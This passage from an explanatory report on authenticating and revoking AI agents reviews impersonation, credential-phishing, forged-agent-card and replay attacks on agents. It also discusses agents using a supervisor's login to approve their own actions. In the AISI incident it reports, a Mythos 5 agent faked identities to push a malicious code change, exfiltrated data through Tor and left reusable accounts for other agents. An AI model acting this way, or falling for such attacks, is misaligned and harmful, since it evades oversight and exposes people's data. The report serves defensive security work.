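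*MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) tests a related attack on agents that use the Model Context Protocol. The attacker alters the information attached to a request so that it appears to come from someone with more permissions, such as an administrator. Attacks on the program that coordinates the agent's tools succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). That average also includes attacks that didn't involve a false identity.

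More recent models still make this mistake. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the data-security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a company inbox filled with invented business records. Varonis then posed as the team lead, emailing from an outside Gmail account to ask for emergency access to a test system. The agent sent back cloud keys, database passwords and server logins. In reply to a more casual request, it sent the records of 247 customers. Both requests worked even when the agent's instructions told it to verify identities first. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were both vulnerable.

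The same agent was better at recognising fake websites than impersonated colleagues. It stopped before granting access to a malicious application because it had inspected the address behind the consent page and found it suspicious. Varonis gives no success rates but reports that more detailed safety instructions reduced failures without preventing credential theft.

### Checks outside the model

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, moves the decision to a gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. If Ana's company used it, the process would be as follows:

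1. Ana's software and the gateway share a secret key. For each message she sends to A1, her software uses the key to compute a code from her name, the session, a hash of the message, the time and a one-time random value.
2. The gateway recomputes the code and compares the two. It also rejects messages that are more than five minutes old or that repeat a random value.
3. If the message passes, the gateway records Ana as the person A1 is currently working for.
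4. When A1 tries to use a tool, its request has to include the identifier of Ana's latest verified message. The gateway checks whether Ana may use that tool on that file, web address or recipient, and allows or refuses the request.

A stranger can still write "Ana has approved this" in a bug report, and A1 may treat the claim as true, but it doesn't change whose rights the gateway applies.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios based on *Agents of Chaos*. Each model faced every scenario five times and failed a scenario if it made even one dangerous tool request. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused in all eight scenarios, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in four, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in three. With the gateway in place, no dangerous request reached a tool.

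That perfect score shows mainly that the policy worked, because Kodathala had told the gateway that the caller wasn't the owner and set the policy to deny non-owners the dangerous tools. A second comparison, using nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, isolates the value of identity. The full system blocked all nine attacks, while rules about files, addresses and recipients blocked only four on their own. In the other five, someone posed as the owner and used a tool that the owner legitimately needed. Without the caller's identity, the system could only permit that tool for everyone or forbid it for everyone.

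In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested certificate checks between organisations. They simulated eight organisations with agents for jobs such as admissions and financial aid, and used two of them for the attacks. Each organisation had its own certificate authority, and the organisations exchanged their authorities' public keys in advance. Nguyen and Husain tested five models on each attack, using five wordings and running each wording three times. A panel of five models judged whether the attack had failed.

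| Attack | Stopped without the relevant check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider has no credential | 20% | 100% |
| An unrecognised authority signed the certificate | 56% | 100% |
| The certificate has expired | 54% | 100% |
| A recognised authority vouches for another organisation's agent | 75% | 100% |
| Someone repeats a completed transaction | 15% | 75% |
| A partner's agent orders a change to the other organisation's records | 16% | 71% |
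| Someone plants an instruction in data (no check targets this) | 51% | 52% |

Without a check, an attack failed only when the model happened to refuse. Certificate checks produced the same result for every model and wording, because ordinary code decided before the request reached the model.

These tests suggest that impersonation is harder when code outside the model checks a signature than when the model decides from text who is speaking. When the model decides, an attacker can try another wording, channel or model until one works. Persuasive text doesn't help against a signature check, so the attacker needs the key, a false credential from an issuer the service accepts, a mistake in the code, or a way around the check.

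There is plenty of evidence that models misjudge identity, but less that external checks would stop a determined attacker. In both Kodathala's study and Nguyen and Husain's, the researchers tested their own system against attacks they had chosen, and no attacker adapted to the checks. Nguyen and Husain's simulation ran as a single process, so no signature crossed a network. Four of their five judges were also models under test, although the judges agreed on 96% of their votes.

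Both systems also have gaps that a red team could look for. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the certificate's expiry date is stored outside the signed data, so someone could presumably change it without invalidating the signature. They say a full deployment would sign the date too. In Kodathala's tests with two agent harnesses, when the harness's own tools for files, commands and web access were left on, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. The company has to disable such tools or keep credentials at the gateway, where the tools can't use them.

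### Look-alike agents and tools

If A2 looks for the supplier's agent and finds an impostor first, the impostor doesn't have to persuade A2 of anything. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) described this risk the same month Google released the protocol. An attacker could publish a forged Agent Card at their own web address and receive the tasks and data meant for the real agent.

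Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million domains for Agent Cards and found 310 valid ones. Two people reviewed the cards and classed 282 as benign, 27 as suspicious and one as malicious. The malicious card told other agents to recommend its own cryptocurrency service, which is manipulation but not impersonation. The reviewers judged only the cards' contents, so they could have classed an exact copy of a supplier's card as benign even if someone else had published it.

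The researchers also asked models to detect deceptive cards. In one test, they altered 60 genuine cards in ten ways each, and the best model caught 97.0% of the altered cards while wrongly flagging one of the 60 originals. On 260 cards the researchers invented, nine models caught between 25.8% and 92.3%. On the 310 real cards, GPT-5.5 caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and wrongly flagged 14 benign ones. Two other models caught all 28 but flagged almost half of the benign cards.

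A company could use such a model as a filter, but this still relies on a model to judge text, and the results again depend heavily on which model is used. Checking a signature more reliably establishes who published a card, although it doesn't show that the card's claims are true.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives a worked example in which a rival poses as a trading bot with a good reputation. If the rival presents the bot's decentralized identifier, it can't produce a matching signature. If it presents its own identifier and claims to be the bot, the signature is valid, but the register returns the rival's name. The second check works only if the other party looks up the identifier and compares the result with the agent it meant to reach. If the other party originally got the bot's supposed identifier from the impostor, every later check would succeed.

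Attackers can also keep an agent's genuine name and replace the model or tools behind it. When Nguyen and Husain swapped an agent's model for another, no agent stopped the attack, because the new model did its job. Comparing the model with the approved one stopped the attack every time. A similar check caught every poisoned tool, but it compared only the names of the tool's module and function, so a poisoned tool that kept those names would presumably have passed. In the version they released for real use, these checks rely on reports from the machine that runs the agent. If an attacker controls that machine, the reports may be false.

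### Stolen and repeated credentials

Okta, which sells identity software, tested whether OpenClaw agents would reveal the credentials they held. Kirk and Daly (2026), in *Phishing the agent*, describe mixed results:

- An agent using a small model without safety training had only to fill in a contact form for an invented pie shop. It put its entire store of credentials, including passwords and access keys, in the field for an email address.
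- An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, in the role of a helpdesk administrator, retrieved a Wi-Fi password and sent it to the attacker. The computer's user had previously given permanent permission to read some stored passwords.
- An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 took orders from an attacker who controlled its owner's Telegram account. It initially kept a login token out of the chat, but disclosed it after a reset had erased its record of the earlier exchange.
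- Another agent handed over a token for a test Gmail account, then warned that this was unsafe and advised its user to revoke the token.

Agents built on Claude models often refused suspicious requests and became more careful after repeated attempts. In IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws*, Kirk said that an attacker has to work "long and slow". Okta gives no success rates, so its tests show that leaks can happen but not how often.

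The Telegram test also shows a limit of the fix proposed in *Agents of Chaos*. The attacker was using the owner's real account, so they would have passed a check of its permanent ID. Requiring messages to be signed with a separate key would have stopped the attacker, unless they had taken that key too.

Attackers may not need to trick an agent if they can find its secrets in public files. Zitadel's *How AI Agents Get Impersonated (and How to Stop It)* reports that the security company GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol in 2025, and that 2,117 of them still worked. Zitadel, which sells identity software, recommends replacing fixed secrets with tokens that expire when the agent's task ends.

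Proof of possession should make a copied token useless, but the tests offer little direct evidence of this. Nguyen and Husain argue that someone with A2's certificate but not its private key couldn't produce a valid signature, but they acknowledge that they didn't measure this. The proof by Xu and colleagues holds even if the attacker controls the network and any number of other agents, but it doesn't protect an agent whose private key has leaked along with its token.

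An attacker can also record a genuine request and send it again. In Nguyen and Husain's test, someone asked an agent to repeat a completed transaction, which the system was supposed to recognise by its number. It missed a quarter of the attempts, partly because the check, though outside the model, relied on the model to write the number to the database, and some models left it out. Kodathala's gateway reads the one-time value from the signed message itself, so the model can't omit it.

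Credentials are also vulnerable when one agent passes work to another. Otsuka and colleagues warn that, unless hardware ties a credential to one running copy of an agent, an agent can present another's identity at any handover. If a request has passed through three agents, checking the last signature doesn't establish that the first two were genuine.

### Deceiving the issuer

An attacker doesn't have to steal a credential if they can get an issuer to sign a false one. Zitadel describes this problem in OAuth, which has an optional feature that lets a program register itself with a login server. If the server accepts anyone, an attacker can register a program that looks as legitimate as A1 and then ask staff to grant it access. The consent page would come from the company's real login server, so Ana would have little reason to be suspicious.

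In November 2025, the Model Context Protocol's specification began to favour having a program publish its description at a web address it controls. The login server can then check the description instead of accepting whatever the program claims. However, someone else's program can point to the same description, so Zitadel recommends also requiring the program to prove that it holds a private key, or having an administrator approve the program.

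Nguyen and Husain tested two false certificates. In one test, an unrecognised authority had signed the impostor's certificate. Checking the impostor's signature wasn't enough, because the impostor held the matching key. The attack always failed once the system also required the certificate to come from a recognised authority. In the other test, a recognised authority vouched for an agent from a different organisation. The remedy was to let each authority certify only its own organisation's agents.

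This second rule limits the harm from a compromised issuer. If an attacker took over the supplier's certificate authority, they could create a false B1 and confirm false bank details, but they couldn't create a false A2 to enter the repository. If they took over the authority at Ana's company, the rule wouldn't protect A2. The agents that forged tokens with stolen signing keys in July 2026 were in a similar position to an attacker who controls the authority, because the services checking those tokens had no basis for rejecting them.

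Issuers that use a model to decide whom to trust can also give credentials to the wrong agents by mistake. In the November 2025 prototype with decentralized identifiers, one agent issued a credential to another that had failed to authenticate itself, although nobody was attacking. A red team would probably find it easier to trick such an issuer than to forge its signature. Ordinary code should therefore decide whether an applicant qualifies for a credential, even if a model handles the conversation.

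### An agent with its supervisor's login

Companies often require a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, which makes that person's login valuable to an attacker. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, examined this risk for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and other institutions. They treated human oversight as an IT system, mapped how information and commands move through it, and looked for ways to attack each part.

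Overseers need extensive rights, including the power to correct an AI system or shut it down. An outsider could steal an overseer's login by deceiving the overseer or intercepting the connection. An agent could also find the login through poorly secured tools and use it to approve its own actions. The system would attribute these approvals to the overseer, so the agent would bypass human oversight. If the agent could also change the logs, it might remove the remaining evidence.

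This analysis is theoretical, and Ditz and colleagues did not test how often an agent would do this or which defences would stop it. They recommend intrusion detection, encryption, training for overseers and regular red teaming. Encryption protects a login from someone who intercepts it, and training may help Ana recognise a fraudulent email. Neither would stop A1 from using a password it had found on her laptop or a session she had left open.

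Requiring a fresh touch of Ana's hardware key for each approval should stop both. To test this, a red team could give a test agent the password and an open session for a dummy supervisor's account, then check whether the repository accepts the agent's approval. The team should also test whether supervisors read what they approve.

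## Can responders stop one agent without stopping the rest?

Suppose the security team gets an alert that something is downloading code unrelated to any open bug. The repository's log attributes the downloads to one copy of A1. Four other copies are fixing bugs, and A2 is halfway through the month's invoices. The team wants to stop that copy and leave everything else running.

If A1 and A2 shared an account, cancelling its credential would stop both, so the team would have to choose between interrupting the invoices and letting the downloads continue. If they cancelled the credential, someone would have to issue A2 a new one, and A1 could read that too if it were stored in the same place.

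### Stopping one copy of A1

If each copy has its own number and key, the team can respond as follows:

1. Identify the copy. The log gives its instance number and the task it was working on.
2. Block new credentials. The team tells the login server to refuse this copy and deletes its SPIRE registration. If the team revoked the current token first, the harness could simply obtain another.
3. Revoke live credentials. The login server marks the copy's token and certificate as invalid and notifies the services that accept them.
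4. End open sessions. The repository may have checked the token only when the connection opened, or may have given A1 a session cookie of its own.
5. Revoke the subagents' tokens. The repository may still accept these, so the login server has to find every token it issued in exchange for A1's.
6. Pause the process and save its memory. The memory may contain the planted instruction that caused the trouble, and ending the process could destroy it.
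7. Change any secret that A1 has read. If it opened a file containing the test server's password, revoking A1's own token doesn't make that password safe.
8. Restore the service. The team fixes the cause and starts a new copy with a new key and none of the old copy's history.

If the team controls the machine, it should pause the process as soon as it identifies the copy. Pausing stops A1 immediately but doesn't stop subagents on other machines or a thief who has copied A1's token, so the team still needs the other steps.

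The team should also disable A1's account rather than delete it. In Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, disabling an agent's identity keeps its records for an investigation. Microsoft warns that deleting the template for a type of agent also deletes the identities created from it, and that the deletion is permanent after 30 days.

### Why revocation takes time

A revoked token may keep working because many services check its signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), an Insinuator post on research by the security company ERNW, reports that an ordinary access token an attacker already holds can work for up to 90 more minutes after an administrator disables the account and cancels its refresh tokens.

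The simplest remedy is to issue tokens that expire sooner, because then nobody has to notify the repository. But the harness has to renew its token more often, so it depends more on the login server.

Alternatively, the issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials, like the one B1's harness downloaded to check A2. The delay before a revocation takes effect depends on how often the issuer updates the list and how long services keep their copies. If the issuer publishes every 10 minutes and a service refreshes its copy every 15, a revoked credential could keep working for about 25 minutes. *Beyond DNS* (2025), which proposes a directory of agents, advises services to keep stored copies for less time than the credentials last.

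A service can avoid most of the delay by checking with the issuer each time it receives a token, a method called introspection in OAuth. But an agent making two requests a second would generate 7,200 checks an hour. Entra ID doesn't offer introspection, and Insinuator reports that Microsoft considers the extra traffic too expensive. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) compares introspection with five-minute tokens and describes the wait for the issuer's answer as acceptable in most cases.

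The login server can also notify services when a session ends or a credential changes. The Shared Signals Framework standardizes how systems send each other signed notices about security events. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines these and other events. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025. The login server can push notices to a service, or the service can collect them at intervals.

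CAEP covers "human or robotic users" (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, 2025). A notice can name a single session, so it could stop one copy of A1, but products may not all support this. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft that sets out what products must support to work together, requires services to recognise an email address or an account name from a particular issuer, but not a session number. If all five copies of A1 use one account name, a notice that every compliant service recognises would stop all five. The draft may still change, because the working group sent it back for revision in September 2026 (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026).

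### Two actions a second

Suppose a thief steals A1's token just after the login server issues it and makes two requests a second. A 60-minute token allows up to 7,200 requests, and a 5-minute token allows up to 600. If a revocation signal takes 30 seconds to reach the repository, the thief can make about 60 more requests after responders send it.

The figure of 60 leaves out the time responders need to notice the theft. Let *r* be the number of actions a second, *L* the token's lifetime, *d* the time before responders act and *s* the signal's delay, with all times in seconds. The thief can take at most

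r × min(L, d + s)

actions. For the same thief, this gives:

| Responders act after | 60-minute token, no signal | 60-minute token, 30-second signal | 5-minute token, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 7,200 | 60 | 600 |
| 2 minutes | 7,200 | 300 | 600 |
| 20 minutes | 7,200 | 2,460 | 600 |
| They never notice | 7,200 | 7,200 | 600 |

The signal does better than the 5-minute token only if responders act within four and a half minutes. A company can use the signal for thefts that somebody notices and still rely on the short lifetime to limit the rest.

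The example assumes that every request succeeds, the repository doesn't limit the rate of requests, and the thief can't renew the token. If A1 itself is misbehaving, its harness can keep renewing the token, so a 5-minute lifetime doesn't limit the damage until the team blocks new credentials. A token that allows a fixed number of uses, like AgentCap's, limits the damage however fast the thief works. But one action may be enough to cause harm, as the change to the supplier's bank details was.

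Short token lifetimes also make outages worse. Suppose the login server fails for 20 minutes and harnesses renew tokens only when they expire. About a third of the agents would lose access during the outage if tokens lasted 60 minutes, but all would lose it within five minutes if tokens lasted 5 minutes. If the repository relied on introspection, they would all stop at once. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable "without eliminating risks".

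During an outage, the repository could accept requests without checking them, which would keep the agents working. But an attacker could then keep using a revoked token by cutting the repository's connection to the login server.

### Measured delays

Revocation can be fast when one company controls both ends. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) tested a checkpoint between agents and cloud systems that fetched updates from a revocation service every five seconds. The checkpoint began refusing every request an average of 2.6 seconds after a revocation, and never took more than 5.2 seconds. When it lost contact with the service, it refused all requests once its stored information expired, a design that puts safety ahead of availability.

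ERNW measured longer delays in Microsoft's version of pushed signals. Its researchers triggered eight kinds of event on four services, three times each, and checked every ten seconds whether a token still worked. SharePoint and Teams usually rejected it within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, and Microsoft Graph took anything from a few seconds to several minutes. An agent taking two actions a second could take 600 in five minutes, as many as it could with a 5-minute token and no signal. Microsoft warns of delays of up to 15 minutes, which would allow 1,800.

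The sample was small, and the events concerned people's accounts, not agents'. Limited support for these signals is a bigger problem than the delays. Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens the researchers could inspect supported the signals. Even at those 33, the program requesting a token chooses whether to ask for one that responds to signals, so a thief with a stolen refresh token can ask for one that doesn't.

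Microsoft lets tokens that respond to signals last up to 28 hours because it relies on the signals instead of expiry. If no event triggers a signal, a thief making two requests a second could take 201,600 actions in that time. Only seven of the 33 services issued such long-lived tokens.

Microsoft has extended the signals to some accounts used by software. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), disabling such an account can now end its access to Microsoft Graph within minutes. This too works only if the program requests the right kind of token.

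### When a signal arrives but has no effect

A service may receive a revocation notice but fail to act on it. In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) set up a login server that sent notices to two receivers. Each receiver was responsible for four gateways, which checked agents' requests before passing them to tools. The researchers then cut the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

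That receiver still accepted the notice, stored it and reported success to the login server. Its four gateways kept accepting the revoked credential and let through all 112 requests sent to them, out of 225 in total. When the researchers repaired the connection, the gateways refused every request. The result was the same in all 60 trials, but the researchers caused the fault themselves, so the test doesn't show how common such faults are.

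Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that could react to a refusal. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 further requests across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation didn't reach them, the agent made 344 further requests. All went through, and 145 changed a file or database. Liu and colleagues conclude that a company should consider a revocation complete only after every gateway has confirmed it and a separate check has found no further changes. Until then, the company could suspend the agent's most dangerous tools.

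Chains of subagents add to the delay. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) simulated a compromised payment agent in a chain of three agents and found that agents kept acting while the revocation spread. A service that checks every link before accepting a token can cut off any branch, but longer chains take longer to check.

### Work that continues without the agent

A1 may have started work that no longer needs its token. For example, it may have scheduled a job on the company's build server that will run overnight under the server's own account. Even if the team revokes A1's token, pauses its process and receives confirmation that its task is cancelled, the job will still run.

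Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, propose a way to deal with such leftovers. The company first stops anyone from issuing new rights based on A1's authority. Each service then refuses new work that depends on that authority and accounts for any such work it has already accepted. The company declares A1 stopped only when every service has reported. If a report is missing, the status remains "indeterminate", even after a timeout.

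Zhu and Wang's method also covers subagents that A1 and A2 share, such as one that looks up suppliers for both. Shutting down the subagent would interrupt A2, but leaving it alone could let it continue A1's work. The method would stop the work done for A1 and let the subagent continue only under A2's authority, if that authority is sufficient by itself. The company therefore needs a record of whose authority each piece of work depends on.

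In a small set of simulated runs, cancelling the task did not stop a job that was already scheduled, and neither did blocking new rights alone. The job failed only when the service carrying it out also refused it. The researchers were testing their own software, and the method can't cover a service that offers no way to check or block its pending work.

An agent can also bind the company to agreements after its credential is revoked. Suppose the company had let A2 place orders with the supplier. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking A2's credential would end its actual authority, but under common law an order could still bind the company if the supplier accepted it in good faith without knowing about the revocation. The company therefore has to tell its trading partners about the revocation, as well as its own services.

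### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to stop agents that were acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and turned off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

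In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI hadn't authorized. Most were part of one long effort by an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5. It proposed a malicious change to a public software project on GitHub, then used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

AISI ran the agents in separate sessions, but one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that agents in separate sessions shared credentials.

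On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change. They ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

The unauthorized activity had begun on July 25. Faster revocation could have saved at most an hour, whereas monitoring the runs live might have saved days. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since introduced live monitoring.

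Stopping only the agent behind the alert would have been risky, because others could use the accounts it had created. Those accounts were on GitHub, so AISI couldn't close them by revoking its own credentials and had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind. Staff also had no quick way to tell which runs were safe to continue. They spent the following hours and days reviewing all 122, which The Record says contained more than 212,000 messages.

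Stopping everything was easier for AISI than it would be for a company whose customers depend on its agents. Even so, AISI took about two months to make its systems safe enough to resume most of the paused work.

### How much to stop

How much the team should stop depends on what the misbehaving agent shares with the others:

| Likely cause | What to stop |
|---|---|
| One copy of A1 read a planted instruction | That copy and any other that read the same text |
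| A1's settings are wrong, or a credential shared by its copies has leaked | Every copy of A1 |
| The model behaves this way without an attacker's help | Every agent that uses the model, including A2 if it does |
| Someone has stolen the login server's signing key | Every token signed with that key |

Separate identities help most when responders need to stop a single agent. Microsoft recommends giving each agent instance its own identity so that an administrator can disable one without affecting the rest. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says an administrator can also disable a "blueprint", the template for all agents of one kind, or temporarily block every agent in the company.

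This design keeps credentials on the blueprint rather than on each instance. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) warns that an attacker who can add a credential to a blueprint can use every identity created from that blueprint. Disabling one copy of A1 would not stop the attacker, so the team would have to disable the blueprint and remove the new credential.

To stop every agent that uses a particular model, the company needs to know which agents those are. It could label each agent's identity with its model and prepare a policy that blocks agents with a given label. Without such a record, the team might have to stop every agent until it worked out which ones were affected.

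It can be hard to tell whether the model is at fault. In AISI's test, agents using Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions in nine of 43 runs, which suggests that copies of the model share a tendency to do so. But the runs used similar tasks, and AISI had set up some of them incorrectly, which led the agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. A different task might not have led to the same behaviour.

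While the cause is uncertain, the team should restrict the agents that could do irreversible harm. It could let all copies of A1 read code but not change it, and let A2 keep reporting mismatched invoices. If A1 had shared passwords or created accounts elsewhere, the team would also have to find and disable them, because someone else could still use them after every copy of A1 was stopped.

If someone steals the signing key, responders can't stop one agent alone, because the thief can forge a token in any name. The company has to replace the key and make every service reject tokens signed with the old one, including those held by A2 and every employee. A2 and the employees can then log in again to get new tokens.

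Stopping too much can also cause problems. Microsoft warns that blocking agents' identities can push teams to run agents under general software accounts, where they are harder to recognise. A mistaken block can take longer to undo than to impose. When an administrator disables a user's account and immediately enables it again, Microsoft says SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to restore access, and Exchange 35 to 40.
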